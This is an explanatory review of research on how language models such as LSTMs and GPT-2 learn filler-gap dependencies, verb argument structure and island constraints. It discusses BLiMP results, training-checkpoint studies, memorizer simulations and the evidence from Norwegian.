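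Models that ranked high on argument structure also tended to rank high on fillers and gaps. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.70 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation). This is not evidence of a shared mechanism, because Graichen and colleagues found correlations between most categories (0.58 on average) and attribute much of the variation to how good each model was at syntax in general.

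The review also shows that the evidence is uneven, with 63 studies of argument structure and other constructions but only 18 of ellipsis and filler-gap dependencies combined. The two groups are not cleanly separated, because the first includes relative clauses, which contain filler-gap dependencies.

### What the category averages hide

Each BLiMP category score is an equally weighted average over several sets of sentence pairs. In four of the seven filler-gap sets, one sentence in each pair has a wh-word where the other has "that". The correct choice is "that" in the two sets without a gap and the wh-word in the two sets with a gap.

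| Correct choice | Acceptable example | LSTM | GPT-2 | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "that" | Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad. | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| "that", longer distance | Christina forgot that all plays that win worry Dana. | 97% | 94% | 92% |
| wh-word | Nina has learned who most men sound like. | 43% | 56% | 77% |
| wh-word, longer distance | Martin did find out what every cashier that shouldn't drink wore. | 14% | 56% | 75% |

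A model that always chose "that" would score 100% on the first two rows and 0% on the last two, and the LSTM's scores on the longer sentences are close to this. Warstadt and colleagues call the category "a cautionary example" because the high scores on sentences without a gap seem to show knowledge of fillers but do not extend to sentences with a gap.

The low scores are also hard to interpret. Suppose that a model favors "that" over the wh-word by b bits, whatever follows. Let f be the number of bits by which the wh-word raises the surprisal of a filled position, and g the number by which it lowers the surprisal of a gap. The model's preference for the acceptable sentence is then:

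- without a gap: b + f
- with a gap: g − b

If b is 5 and both f and g are 3, the model favors the correct sentence by 8 bits without a gap and the wrong one by 2 bits with a gap. It fails every gap pair of this kind even though the filler shifts its predictions in the right direction in both cases. Adding the two preferences cancels b and leaves f + g, the licensing interaction. This is why the same LSTM could do well in the four-sentence experiments and badly here.

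The same imbalance appears in newer models. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on BLiMP. All scored at least 97% on the two sets without a gap. On sentences with a gap, they scored between 22% and 50% for the shorter sentences and between 10% and 22% for the longer ones.

The scores behind the argument-structure average are just as uneven. One set tests whether a verb can take an object, as in "A lot of actresses' nieces have toured that art gallery" and "\*A lot of actresses' nieces have coped that art gallery". GPT-2 scored 49% on these pairs, while the 5-gram model scored 91%. Yet GPT-2 did well when tested on whether a verb can appear without an object, which is the knowledge that gap tests require. Two of the nine sets instead test whether the subject is animate, as in "Danielle visited Irene" and "\*The eye visited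 Irene".

Larger models can score much higher with help. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) gave models a written explanation of the relevant grammatical rule and had them reason before choosing a sentence. GPT-4o reached 95.2% on BLiMP pairs and Claude Sonnet reached 92.7%. These scores measure how well a model applies a rule it has just read, which is a different ability from predicting a gap while processing ordinary text.

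BLiMP also has no direct test of gaps in relative clauses. Three of the filler-gap sets contain relative clauses in their acceptable sentences, such as "Joel discovered the vase that Patricia might take". The unacceptable partner is an embedded question, "\*Joel discovered what Patricia might take the vase". A model can therefore choose correctly by detecting the error in the question, without having learned anything about the gap in the relative clause.

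## Which do models learn first, verb classes or relative-clause gaps?

GPT-2 learns what kinds of phrase verbs take well before it learns to predict gaps in relative clauses. Jian and Manning found this by testing both abilities in copies of the model saved at successive stages of training. They also concluded that GPT-2 learns general classes before it learns how individual words behave, but other researchers have since disputed this second conclusion.

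### Two accounts of learning

Linguists disagree about how children learn which phrases go with which verbs. In the abstraction-first account, children form general categories early, such as verbs that take a recipient, and use them to learn new verbs. Young children can understand an unfamiliar verb from the structure of its sentence, and they sometimes extend a pattern too far, as in "you can't happy me".

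In the exemplar-first account, children start by storing exemplars, which are specific pieces of language they have heard, and general patterns emerge slowly from these. This would explain why young children often use a verb only with the nouns and structures they have heard it with.

A learner that acquires abstractions first should treat "give" like "sell" and unlike "walk" before it learns how "give" differs from "sell". A learner that starts from exemplars should pick up the peculiarities of each verb before it groups verbs into classes.

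### The checkpoints and the sentences

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at a given step of its training. Each step is one update to the model after it processes a batch of text. Jian and Manning's checkpoints came from Stanford CRFM (2021), a research center that trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on web text five times. Each run started from different random values and lasted 400,000 steps. Jian and Manning used 450 checkpoints per run. They reported one run in detail and confirmed the results in three.

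The documentation for Propulsion's *Mistral*, the software behind these models, lists a checkpoint every 10 steps up to step 100 and every 50 steps from there to step 2,000. Jian and Manning give the batch size as 32, but *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) gives about half a million tokens per step for the same models, which corresponds to 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Jian and Manning's figure may be the batch size for a single processor. At half a million tokens per step, the model had processed about 50 million tokens by step 100 and 500 million by step 1,000.

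The first experiment used Wikipedia sentences with verbs from four classes. The researchers found candidates automatically and then checked them by hand.

| Verb class | Verbs | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *to*-dative | 35 | 1,841 | Chipotle gave away free burritos to the |
| Motion | 36 | 1,942 | Toby accordingly goes to the |
| Reciprocal | 16 | 465 | Orr had refused to speak with the |
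| Spray-load | 16 | 404 | Ray and Devon then sprayed the table with the |

Jian and Manning compared dative verbs with motion verbs, which both use "to", and reciprocal verbs with spray-load verbs, which both use "with". Because each pair shares a preposition, the preposition cannot explain a difference between the two classes. The word after the preposition should begin to name a recipient for dative verbs, a destination for motion verbs, a partner for reciprocal verbs and a substance for spray-load verbs.

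The second experiment used 1,000 transitivity pairs from BLiMP, such as the one with "astounded" and "fallen". It also used 824 dative relative-clause pairs, such as the one about selling land, and 288 reciprocal relative-clause pairs, such as "The person that Optimus spoke with" paired with "The person thinks that Optimus spoke with".

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

To find out when the model began to distinguish two contexts, Jian and Manning compared its predictions for every possible next word. They used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are:

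D(P, Q) = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)], where M = ½(P + Q)

H is entropy, the average surprisal of a word drawn from the distribution:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

With natural logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to log 2, about 0.693, for distributions with no words in common.

Suppose that the only possible next words are "moved" and "the", with these invented probabilities:

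| Context | "moved" | "the" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: The person that they sold the land to | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Q: The person thinks that they sold the land to | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| M: average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |

The divergence is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. It would be about 0.01 if the probabilities were 0.57 and 0.43 in one context and the reverse in the other.

With this measure, the experimenter doesn't have to choose particular words to compare. The measure also rises smoothly from zero, whereas accuracy can jump suddenly even when the underlying probabilities change gradually. However, it doesn't show whether the model's predictions differ in the right direction. A model that predicted "the" after the relative clause and "moved" after the "thinks" sentence would have the pattern backwards and still score 0.368.

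### Learning about items and learning about classes

In the first experiment, the researchers averaged the model's predictions over all sentences containing a given verb to get one distribution per verb. They then calculated the divergence between the distributions for each pair of verbs.

The item-level measure is a verb's average divergence from the other verbs in its class. If it rises for "sell", the model has learned something about "sell" that doesn't apply to dative verbs in general.

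The class-level measure is the share of verbs that are closer to their own class than to the other. For "sell", there are 34 divergences from other dative verbs and 36 from motion verbs. It counts towards the share if the divergences from motion verbs are significantly larger (p < 0.001) under a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the numbers in two groups.

For dative and motion verbs, the class-level measure rose 50 steps before the item-level one, which is the interval between neighboring checkpoints and so the smallest lead the data could show. For reciprocal and spray-load verbs, the two measures rose together. Verbs within a class kept diverging until the end of training, long after the difference between classes had peaked.

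Jian and Manning also tracked two nouns that are typical recipients, "public" and "family", and two that are typical destinations, "airport" and "scene". During training, the probability of "family" rose and fell in similar ways after different dative verbs for longer than it did after different motion verbs. This also suggests that the model learned properties of the class before those of individual verbs.

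For comparison, they built an exemplar-first baseline that counted which words appeared near each verb in the same training text. With little data, each dative verb had occurred with different words, so the dative verbs diverged from one another in the baseline, which did not happen early in GPT-2's training. The baseline's dative verbs became more similar as the counts grew, and the two classes separated only after that.

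In the second experiment, the item-level measure was the average divergence between the two sentences in each pair. For the class-level measure, the researchers treated "sell" with a gap and "sell" without one as separate items and tested whether "sell" with a gap was closer to other verbs with gaps. The two measures rose together for both transitivity and relative clauses.

This is weaker evidence for abstraction than it may appear. If the averaged predictions for gap and no-gap sentences move apart, the predictions within individual pairs must also move apart, so the item-level measure has to rise too. The experiment therefore had little chance of showing that the model learned the class before individual sentences. It could have shown the model learning a few sentences before generalising, but it didn't.

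### The order of learning

Each kind of knowledge began to appear at a different point in training.

| What the model distinguishes | When the difference appears | Approximate tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive and intransitive verbs | before step 100 | under 50 million |
| Verb classes, such as dative and motion | after step 100 | over 50 million |
| Gap or no gap after reciprocal verbs | median step 950 | 500 million |
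| Gap or no gap after dative verbs | median step 1,900 | 1 billion |

By step 300, dative and motion verbs were already clearly separate. For gaps, Jian and Manning found the step after which each verb's divergence stayed at least 0.01 above its average from the first 30 steps, then took the median across verbs. They describe relative clauses as emerging after step 1,000, although the reciprocal median is slightly earlier. The order was the same in all three runs.

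The runs differed only in their random seeds, so this stability shows that the order doesn't depend on the seed. Another model or another body of text might still produce a different order.

### Why did gaps appear at different times?

The median times at which gaps appeared after "spoke with" and "sold the land to" were 950 steps apart (p < 10⁻⁸). If the model had learned a single rule for all relative clauses at one moment, both should have appeared at about the same time. Jian and Manning conclude that the model learns gaps separately for each verb class.

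However, the two sets of sentences differ in preposition as well as verb. "With" almost always comes before a noun phrase, but "to" can also introduce a verb, as in "They sold the land to pay their debts". This continuation is possible with or without a filler, so any probability the model gives it makes the two contexts look more alike.

The dative sentences also have an object, which adds distance between the blank and the word that distinguishes the two contexts ("person" or "thinks" before "that"). In the examples above, that word is the fifth back from the blank after "spoke with" but the seventh after "sold the land to". Motion verbs could help separate these explanations, because "the town that they walked to" has "to" but no object. Jian and Manning left them out because their frames needed a verb that could combine with a person.

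Slower learning of the verbs themselves may also have contributed. The difference between reciprocal and spray-load verbs peaked around step 1,000, but the difference between dative and motion verbs didn't peak until around step 3,000.

Constructions that models learn at different times can still share a mechanism. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, which studied another family of models, the mechanism for embedded questions was close to its final strength by step 4,000. The mechanism for pseudo-clefts ("What they sold was the land"), which are about 15 times rarer, was still below its final strength at step 10,000, but the two constructions eventually shared a mechanism. Similarly, a model could start with a narrow rule for "spoke with" and extend it, or learn a general rule that takes longer to affect its predictions after "to".

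### A memorizer can show the same order

In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) challenge the use of the order of the two measures as evidence of abstraction. They simulated learners that only memorize. Each learner kept a separate record for each of 71 artificial verbs, and nothing it learned about one verb affected another. The verbs were divided into two classes of 35 and 36. Verbs in the same class shared some preferred words, and each verb also had some of its own.

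The simulations used essentially the same criteria as Jian and Manning, and many of these memorizers appeared to learn classes first, because the class-level test depends on how divergences rank, while the item-level test requires a minimum size. Suppose every divergence within a class is 0.001 and every divergence between classes is 0.002. All the verbs pass the class-level test because the divergences between classes are always larger, but the item-level average is far below the threshold of 0.01.

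Which measure rises first then depends on how strongly the learner reacts to each observation. In one set of simulations, the learner estimated the probability of a word as:

(count + k) / (n + kV)

Here n is the number of words observed after the verb, V is the vocabulary size (1,000), and a larger k makes the learner rely less on a few observations. After one observation of "public", a learner with k = 0.001 gives "public" a probability of about 0.5, so it will treat two verbs as very different if their first observed words differ. A learner with k = 1 gives "public" a probability of only 0.002, so a chance difference in first words has little effect, and the learner can gather evidence from the words that verbs in a class share.

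| Memorizing learner | Class first | Item first | Tie or no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.1 | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| k = 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| k = 1 | 70% | 17% | 13% |
| No reaction to chance observations | 85% | 12% | 3% |

Jian and Manning's baseline used the same formula with k = 0.5 but a much larger vocabulary, so the values of k are not directly comparable. The simulations still show that a single item-first baseline cannot represent all exemplar learners.

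Houghton and Kapatsinski claim that the order of the two measures cannot settle the question, not that GPT-2 is a memorizer. They also doubt that a neural network has two separate kinds of knowledge, one of which could be learned first. To learn which words follow "give", a model has to learn many of the properties that "give" shares with "sell", so knowledge of the verb includes knowledge of its class.

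This criticism seems to refute the 50-step lead, but it doesn't affect the finding that gaps are learned later. It also doesn't explain how the model distinguishes the relative-clause pairs. Jian and Manning built those sentences from templates, and the model is very unlikely to have memorized what follows "The person that Optimus spoke with". It must have generalized from other sentences, though perhaps only by learning a rule about surface patterns.

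### Could a linear rule explain the result?

Even at the end of training, the divergence shows only that the model distinguishes the two contexts. The surface rule described earlier that predicts a gap whenever "that" follows a noun would also separate every relative-clause pair. So would a rule that applied only to sentences beginning with "The person that", because every gap sentence begins that way.

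Replacing "thinks" with a range of verbs removed the false signal that "thinks" caused early in training, but the gap sentences still share their first three words. A stronger test would run the same checkpoints on "The fact that they sold the land to" and on sentences with extra clauses, and check whether a verb becomes more probable where there is a gap.

The order of learning also matches how much context each distinction requires. The last word is enough to distinguish "astounded" from "fallen". To distinguish dative from motion verbs, the model has to use a verb at least three words back, and for the gap examples it has to use a word five or seven words back.

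Michaelov and colleagues found that models gradually learn to use longer sequences. They compared the probabilities that models gave to words in about 78,000 contexts with n-gram probabilities from the training text. The models' predictions first came to resemble the overall frequency of each word, then two-word statistics, and so on up to five-word sequences. This happened in four of the five GPT-2 small runs that Stanford released, in models with up to 12 billion parameters, and in two types of non-transformer network.

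A model that learned in this way would acquire transitivity first and gaps last, even if it had no preference for abstraction. Five-word statistics cannot be the whole explanation, because the last four words are the same in both sentences of each gap example. But a model that gradually learned to use more context could explain the order, including why learning starts earlier for reciprocal verbs.

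Frequency is another possible cause, as Jian and Manning acknowledge. Almost every sentence provides evidence about whether some verb takes an object, but gaps after a preposition are rare even compared with other gaps, as the *Wall Street Journal* counts showed. To separate frequency from difficulty, researchers would have to change how often each construction occurs in the training text.

### Errors that last through training

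Models can also learn the wrong thing early. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer with Meta's OPT design on 100 million words, an amount meant to be closer to a child's experience. They tested its checkpoints on all 67 sets of BLiMP pairs. For each set, they compared the perplexity (the exponential of the average surprisal per token) of the acceptable and unacceptable sentences.

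In 34 sets, the model favored the acceptable sentences both early and late in training. In nine, it favored the unacceptable sentences early and the acceptable ones late. In the other 24, it favored the unacceptable sentences in both periods, although in one of these sets its preference had switched to the acceptable sentences by the last few checkpoints. There were no sets in which it favored the acceptable sentences early and the unacceptable ones late.

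The model made lasting errors on two of the seven filler-gap sets, four of the nine argument-structure sets, and verb agreement across a relative clause. The table gives typical pairs from five sets.

| Knowledge tested | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Model's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wh-word with a gap | Nina has learned who most men sound like. | \*Nina has learned that most men sound like. | wrong |
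| "Tough" construction | Patrick is irritating to talk to. | \*Patrick is about to talk to. | wrong |
| Agreement across a relative clause | Boys that annoy Natalie suffer. | \*Boys that annoy Natalie suffers. | wrong |
| Verb that takes an object | They have toured that gallery. | \*They have coped that gallery. | right |
| Verb that takes no object | Robert has saluted. | \*Robert has gone to. | wrong |

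Manna and colleagues attribute these errors to the frequency of word pairs. According to their Bigram Hypothesis, a model goes through an early stage in which it predicts each word mainly from the one before. If word pairs favor the unacceptable sentence at that stage, the model forms a wrong expectation that is hard to undo. In a large corpus of American English, for example, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does. This puts the "tough" sentence, which contains "irritating", at a large disadvantage, and the evidence against "about" comes only at the end, where "talk to" has no object.

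The researchers assessed this hypothesis by hand. They set aside ten of the 24 sets with lasting errors, either because the model's preference was weak or because the sentences were badly matched. They judged that 12 of the remaining 14 fit the hypothesis, as did all 30 usable sets in which the model was right from the start. But they already knew the model's preferences when they made these judgments, and had not yet tested the predictions of an actual bigram model trained on the same text.

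One of the badly matched sets tests verbs without objects. "Gone to" is a very common sequence and "saluted" is a rare word, so the model's preference may be weak evidence of what it knows about transitivity. Averaging surprisal over tokens makes the problem worse, because the extra "to" is easy to predict and lowers the average. GPT-2 did well on the same set when Warstadt and colleagues compared total probabilities.

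The hypothesis also combines two claims, that word pairs cause the errors and that the model cannot unlearn them because it learned them early. The first claim is plausible for the pairs with "who" and "that", because "that" follows verbs far more often than "who" does. This difference is the bias b in the earlier calculation, and it can outweigh a filler's effect on the gap.

The second claim is harder to support. "Learned that" is more common than "learned who" throughout training, so the bias would remain even in a model that had made no early mistake. To show that early learning is responsible, researchers would have to change the early training and find that the later errors disappear.

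The training run was also short. At the settings that Manna and colleagues list, its 30,800 steps amount to about 1 billion tokens, counting repeated text. Jian and Manning's GPT-2 had processed about that much when it began to distinguish gaps after dative verbs, at step 1,900 of 400,000. In Manna and colleagues' run, the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, was set to increase for the first 32,000 steps, so it was still rising when training ended. Some of the errors might have disappeared with more training.

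## Do models know where a gap is not allowed?

A model that has learned to expect a gap after a filler may still expect gaps where speakers reject them. Most tests of permitted gaps cannot detect this, because a model that linked every filler to any later gap would do well on them. In an island sentence, the filler comes before the gap as usual, and only the structure between them makes the sentence unacceptable.

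Islands are also harder to learn from text, since nothing marks a gap as forbidden. A learner has to infer the restriction from the absence of sentences that violate it, but many acceptable sentences are absent too, such as those with six clauses between filler and gap. Children are nevertheless sensitive to some islands from about age three, according to experiments cited in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. Many linguists take this as evidence that children have inborn knowledge of grammar.

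A weakness of island tests is that a model can pass because it has stopped tracking the filler, since passing only requires that the filler have little or no effect on the model's predictions.

### Extraction from a relative clause

Relative clauses are islands even though they contain gaps of their own. Linguists call a link out of an island extraction, from the idea that the filler has moved out of it. Here is an ordinary sentence with a relative clause:

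The family bought [the painting [that __ depicted the duke]] last year.

The gap before "depicted" links to "painting". Asking about the duke produces an unacceptable embedded question:

\*I know [who the family bought [the painting [that __ depicted __]] last year].

The intended meaning is clear. "Painting" already fills the subject gap, so the gap after "depicted" has to link to "who", which is outside the relative clause. Replacing the relative clause with a prepositional phrase makes the sentence acceptable, as in "I know who the family bought the painting by __ last year". The filler is six words from the gap in this version and seven in the unacceptable one, so distance does not explain the difference.

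The hierarchical rule described earlier, that a gap must be inside the clause that follows its filler, does not exclude the starred sentence either, because the relative clause is inside the embedded question. To reject the sentence, a model also has to distinguish relative clauses from other constituents and treat them as barriers.

### The 2018 island experiments

Wilcox and colleagues tested their two LSTMs on several islands by comparing the licensing interaction for a gap inside an island with that for a permitted gap. An interaction of zero inside the island would be the strongest evidence of learning, but they also accepted a significant reduction because people do not always treat gaps in islands as impossible. The examples below are slightly shortened.

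| Position of the gap | Example | Google LSTM | Wikipedia LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Whether" question | \*I know what Alex said whether your friend devoured __. | reduced | reduced, but not significantly compared with a "that" clause |
| Adjunct clause | \*I know what the patron got mad after the librarian placed __ on the shelf. | reduced | reduced |
| Relative clause in the object | \*I know who the family bought the painting that depicted __. | reduced | reduced |
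| Relative clause in the subject | \*I know who the painting that depicted __ fetched a high price. | reduced with "which", not with "that" | reduced |
| Prepositional phrase in the subject | \*I know who the painting by __ fetched a high price. | not reduced | reduced, but also in the object, where English allows the gap |

The relative-clause tests used 21 sets of sentences, with "that" and "which" versions in both positions. Seven of the eight comparisons showed a significant reduction. Neither model learned the restriction on prepositional phrases in subjects. The Google model allowed gaps in prepositional phrases everywhere, while the Wikipedia model treated them as islands everywhere.

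However, gaps inside subjects are difficult to score. Lan and colleagues point out that such a gap is not yet an error when it appears, because a second gap later in the sentence can make it acceptable. A model that assigns low surprisal to the first gap may therefore be right.

Another 2018 study, by Shammur Chowdhury and Roberto Zamparelli, was more negative. They argued that their networks were responding to word order and sentence complexity, not to islands. Island sentences often contain an extra clause, and a model might lose track of a filler in any complicated sentence.

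The "whether" test partly addresses this objection. "Alex said that your friend devoured" and "Alex said whether your friend devoured" are equally complex, but the Google model's interaction was significantly smaller with "whether". The tests of adjuncts and relative clauses had no such control, because their permitted gaps were in simpler sentences with no additional clause around the gap.

### Does the expectation return after the island?

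An island blocks a filler only until the island ends, and a gap further on is allowed. Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019), in *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models*, used this fact to separate island knowledge from a loss of the filler. Their test included sentences like these, shortened here:

- \*I know who [the count that insulted __] talked with the hostess.
- I know who [the count that insulted the hostess] talked with __ on the balcony.

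If a model stops tracking "who" when the relative clause begins, "who" should have no effect on its predictions after "talked with" either. A model that follows the structure should instead suppress its expectation of a gap while inside the relative clause and recover it afterwards. The researchers compare this to a stack, in which the last item added is the first removed.

They tested the same two LSTMs, a 5-gram model and Transformer-XL, with 100 sentences for each condition. They measured the filler's effect on gaps and on filled positions separately. The table shows the results for gaps.

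| Position of the gap | Google LSTM | Wikipedia LSTM | Transformer-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a relative clause | suppressed | suppressed | suppressed |
| After the relative clause | partly recovered | partly recovered | partly recovered |
| Inside an adjunct clause | suppressed | suppressed | suppressed |
| After the adjunct clause | partly recovered | no clear recovery | no clear recovery |

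In the Google model, a filler lowered the surprisal of a gap by only about 1 bit inside an island, where gaps are forbidden, but by 2 to 5 bits after the island, where they are permitted. The filler thus made a forbidden gap about twice as probable and a permitted one 4 to 32 times as probable. The 5-gram model showed no effect anywhere.

Loss of the filler cannot explain the recovery after relative clauses, because the later gap is further from "who", with a whole clause between them. But the models seem to lose some information, because the filler's effect after an island was always weaker than in a sentence with no island (p < 0.001). For filled positions, only the Google model showed a significant recovery, and only after relative clauses. For adjunct clauses, loss of the filler remains a possible explanation in two of the three models.

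A second experiment in the paper tested whether models track two subjects at once. In "The diamond that the thief stole glittered", the verb for "thief" ("stole") must come before the verb for "diamond" ("glittered"). The researchers compared this order with the reverse, "The diamond that the thief glittered stole", in 40 sets of sentences. All three neural models assigned lower surprisal to the correct order, while the 5-gram model showed no significant difference.

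Most of the difference appeared at the second verb. After "The diamond that the thief", "stole" and "glittered" were about equally likely, so the models had not lowered the probability of the verb that fits "diamond". After "stole", however, they strongly favored "glittered". They were better at predicting the outer clause's verb after the relative clause than at ruling it out inside the relative clause.

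### A language with different islands

A network might also be unable to link a filler to a gap inside certain kinds of clause, whatever text it was trained on. It would then appear to follow English island constraints without having learned them. *Neural Networks Can Learn Patterns of Island-insensitivity in Norwegian* (Kobzeva, Arehalli and colleagues, 2023) tested this possibility with Norwegian, which allows gaps inside embedded questions, as in the equivalent of "We were afraid of something we did not know what __ was".

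The researchers trained three LSTMs on 113 million tokens of Norwegian Wikipedia and compared one of them with the English Wikipedia LSTM on 48 matched sets of sentences. In English, a filler had no detectable effect inside a "whether" question, but in Norwegian it had about as much effect there as in a "that" clause. Because the networks had the same architecture and training settings, and the two collections of text were similar in size and type, the difference must come largely from the languages.

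The Norwegian models also learned restrictions that the two languages share. A filler had much less effect inside complex subjects and adjunct clauses than in permitted positions. The adjunct test included a control that was missing in 2018, a sentence whose gap is inside a permitted "that" clause. This sentence has as many clauses as the island sentence, but the filler had a significantly larger effect in it (p < 0.001), so complexity alone does not explain the smaller effect in adjuncts.

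Some effect remained inside the adjunct islands. It went in the direction expected for a permitted gap in about 65% to 70% of cases, although it was usually smaller than 1 bit. Norwegian speakers accept gaps in some kinds of adjunct clause more readily than in others, so the remaining effect may partly reflect this variation.

Kobzeva and colleagues extended this work in 2025 with GPT-2 models trained on the same amount of text as the LSTMs. They tested relative clauses as well as questions, with 50 sets of sentences per test, but only in Norwegian. Norwegian introduces a relative clause with "som" and a reported statement with "at", whereas English can use "that" for both. This distinction removes an ambiguity from the test, but it also makes the test easier for the models, because "som" is a more reliable sign of a gap than "that".

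In these studies, relative clauses only supplied fillers. The researchers did not test whether relative clauses themselves act as islands in Norwegian.

| Position of the gap | English | English models | Norwegian | Norwegian models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a complex subject | forbidden | little effect of a filler | forbidden | little effect of a filler |
| Object of a "whether" question | forbidden | reduced effect | allowed | at least as large as in a "that" clause for most measures |
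| Subject of a question with "when", "where", "how" or "why" | forbidden | reduced, but about 1 bit remains | allowed | clear effect on gaps, though reduced in GPT-2 |

The last row shows a partial failure in English. The 1-bit effect is about as large as the effect for some permitted gaps, so the models seem to treat the forbidden gap as possible. Overall, the models usually showed a smaller effect inside islands than outside them, which met the relative criterion. They met the strict criterion, no detectable effect inside islands, only about half the time.

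The researchers checked about 6,400 candidate sentences from the training text by hand to find out what the Norwegian models could have learned from. Among 5,688 embedded questions, 33 contained a gap for a filler outside the question. The filler came from a relative clause in 30 cases, from topicalization in three, and from a question in none. Yet the models also expected such gaps after question words. They may have generalized from relative clauses to questions. But the Norwegian word for "whether", "om", can also mean "about", and the researchers note that its wider use might have led the models to the right predictions for the wrong reasons.

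Another result supports part of the complexity objection. When every added clause began with "that", the filler's effect had mostly disappeared by the third clause in both languages, but without "that" it often lasted through four. The grammar allows all these gaps, and English speakers do not find a gap two clauses down less acceptable when "that" is present. The filler's effect can therefore fade even where no island intervenes, so island tests need controls with matching clauses.

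The two papers draw different conclusions about human learning. In 2023, the researchers wrote that the importance of inborn biases should be reassessed in light of their results. In 2025, they concluded that current evidence does not support the claim that islands can be learned without such biases. Their Wikipedia models had seen about as much language as a child hears by age 8 to 13. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* also cites models that failed to learn two kinds of island from 10 to 100 million words.

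### When a second gap rescues the first

Some gaps inside islands become acceptable if the sentence has another gap in the right place. Lan and colleagues tested two such patterns.

| Pattern | One gap | Two gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gap | \*I know who Mary's talking to __ insulted John. | I know who Mary's talking to __ insulted __. |
| Across-the-board extraction | \*I know who Mary talked to __ yesterday and will insult you tomorrow. | I know who Mary talked to __ yesterday and will insult __ tomorrow. |

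In the parasitic-gap sentences, "Mary's talking to" is a noun phrase, like "Mary's friendship with". It is the subject of "insulted" and therefore an island, but the gap inside it is acceptable if "insulted" also lacks an object. Phrases joined by "and" are normally islands too, but in across-the-board extraction a filler can link to a gap in one of them if it also links to a gap in the other.

These patterns are a demanding test because two simple rules fail on them. A model that allowed no gaps in islands would reject the grammatical sentences, and one that predicted no gaps after the first would miss the second. The model has to base its prediction at the second position on both the filler and the earlier gap.

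The 2019 recovery study had already included sentences of this kind. In both LSTMs, a filler made the second gap more expected in "I know who the old man that insulted __ talked loudly with __" than in "\*I know who __ talked very loudly with __" (p < 0.001). The LSTMs had matched the filler with the ordinary subject gap but not with the gap inside the relative clause. Transformer-XL showed the same difference for relative clauses but not for adjunct clauses.

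Lan and colleagues tested many more sentences on the Google LSTM, the Wikipedia LSTM, GPT-2 and GPT-3. They wrote small grammars to generate sets of sentences for the four-sentence design and took measurements at the second gap. The 2022 manuscript reports 6,144 sets for parasitic gaps and 5,552 for across-the-board extraction. A model succeeded on a set if the licensing interaction was positive.

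On parasitic gaps, GPT-3 succeeded on about 98% of the sets and the other three models on 69% to 88%. On across-the-board extraction, all four models scored between 90% and 99%. But when the researchers compared the two continuations directly in simple examples like those above, all four models gave the ungrammatical word a higher probability.

Lan and colleagues conclude that the models have not learned these patterns. They consider even a 1% failure rate significant, because many failures involve simple sentences with common words. This standard seems too high, since human raters err more than 1% of the time on BLiMP's filler-gap pairs, most of which are simpler. The models' outright preference for the wrong word is stronger evidence of a problem, though word frequency may contribute to that preference.

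The researchers then asked whether the network or its training text was responsible. They retrained the Wikipedia LSTM on its original text plus 5,440 sentences with parasitic gaps and 2,980 with across-the-board extraction. They excluded any training sentence that shared a pair of word choices with the test sentences, so the model could not succeed by memorizing combinations of words.

| Success rate of the Wikipedia LSTM | Before | After |
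|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps | 77% | 100% |
| Across-the-board extraction | 88% | 98% |

Lan and colleagues tentatively infer that the network can learn the patterns but that ordinary text contains too few examples. They argue that people, who learn the patterns anyway, must have some inborn bias that the network lacks. But the same grammars generated the added sentences and the test sentences, so the phrases were in the same order in both. The network may have learned that order without learning how the two gaps depend on each other. The experiment added thousands of examples, far more than a minimum, so it also doesn't show how many the network needs.

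Other researchers have questioned the test sentences. *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* (2025) identifies three problems: ambiguous words, complicated noun phrases around the parasitic gap, and other possible ways to repair the ungrammatical sentences. Its results indicate that the quality of the sentences significantly affects surprisal at the critical words. In the example above, "Mary's" is ambiguous because it can also be short for "Mary is". "I know who Mary is talking to" is already a complete sentence, so we shouldn't expect a model that parses it this way to predict a second gap.

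Larger models do better with other sentences. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, GPT-4 judged English parasitic gaps almost perfectly and Norwegian ones well. The parasitic gap came before the gap that supports it in some test sentences and after it in others, so a rule tied to one order would not be enough. This shows that a language model can learn the pattern, but it does not refute the argument about children, because GPT-4 was trained on far more text than any person encounters.

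### Islands that depend on the verbs

The rule against a gap in only one of the phrases joined by "and" has exceptions. English speakers generally accept "I know what she looked down and saw __" but are doubtful about "I know what she hates art and loves __". Both sentences have a gap only in the second verb phrase, so a rule based only on structure would allow both or exclude both.

*Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) compared models with people on such sentences. The human ratings came from an earlier study by Abigail Fergus and colleagues, in which 442 people rated questions with 46 verb combinations from 1 to 7. About 20 people rated each combination. Boguraev and Mahowald turned 33 of these questions into embedded questions, made 400 pairs of sentences from each by varying the other words, and calculated the average licensing interaction.

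The study tested 25 models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. In every model, the interaction tended to be larger for combinations that people rated as more acceptable, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.80. A linear relation with a model's scores would therefore account for 29% to 64% of the variation in ratings. Most models also preferred a gap outright in the four combinations that people rated highest, but this preference was much less common in the four rated lowest.

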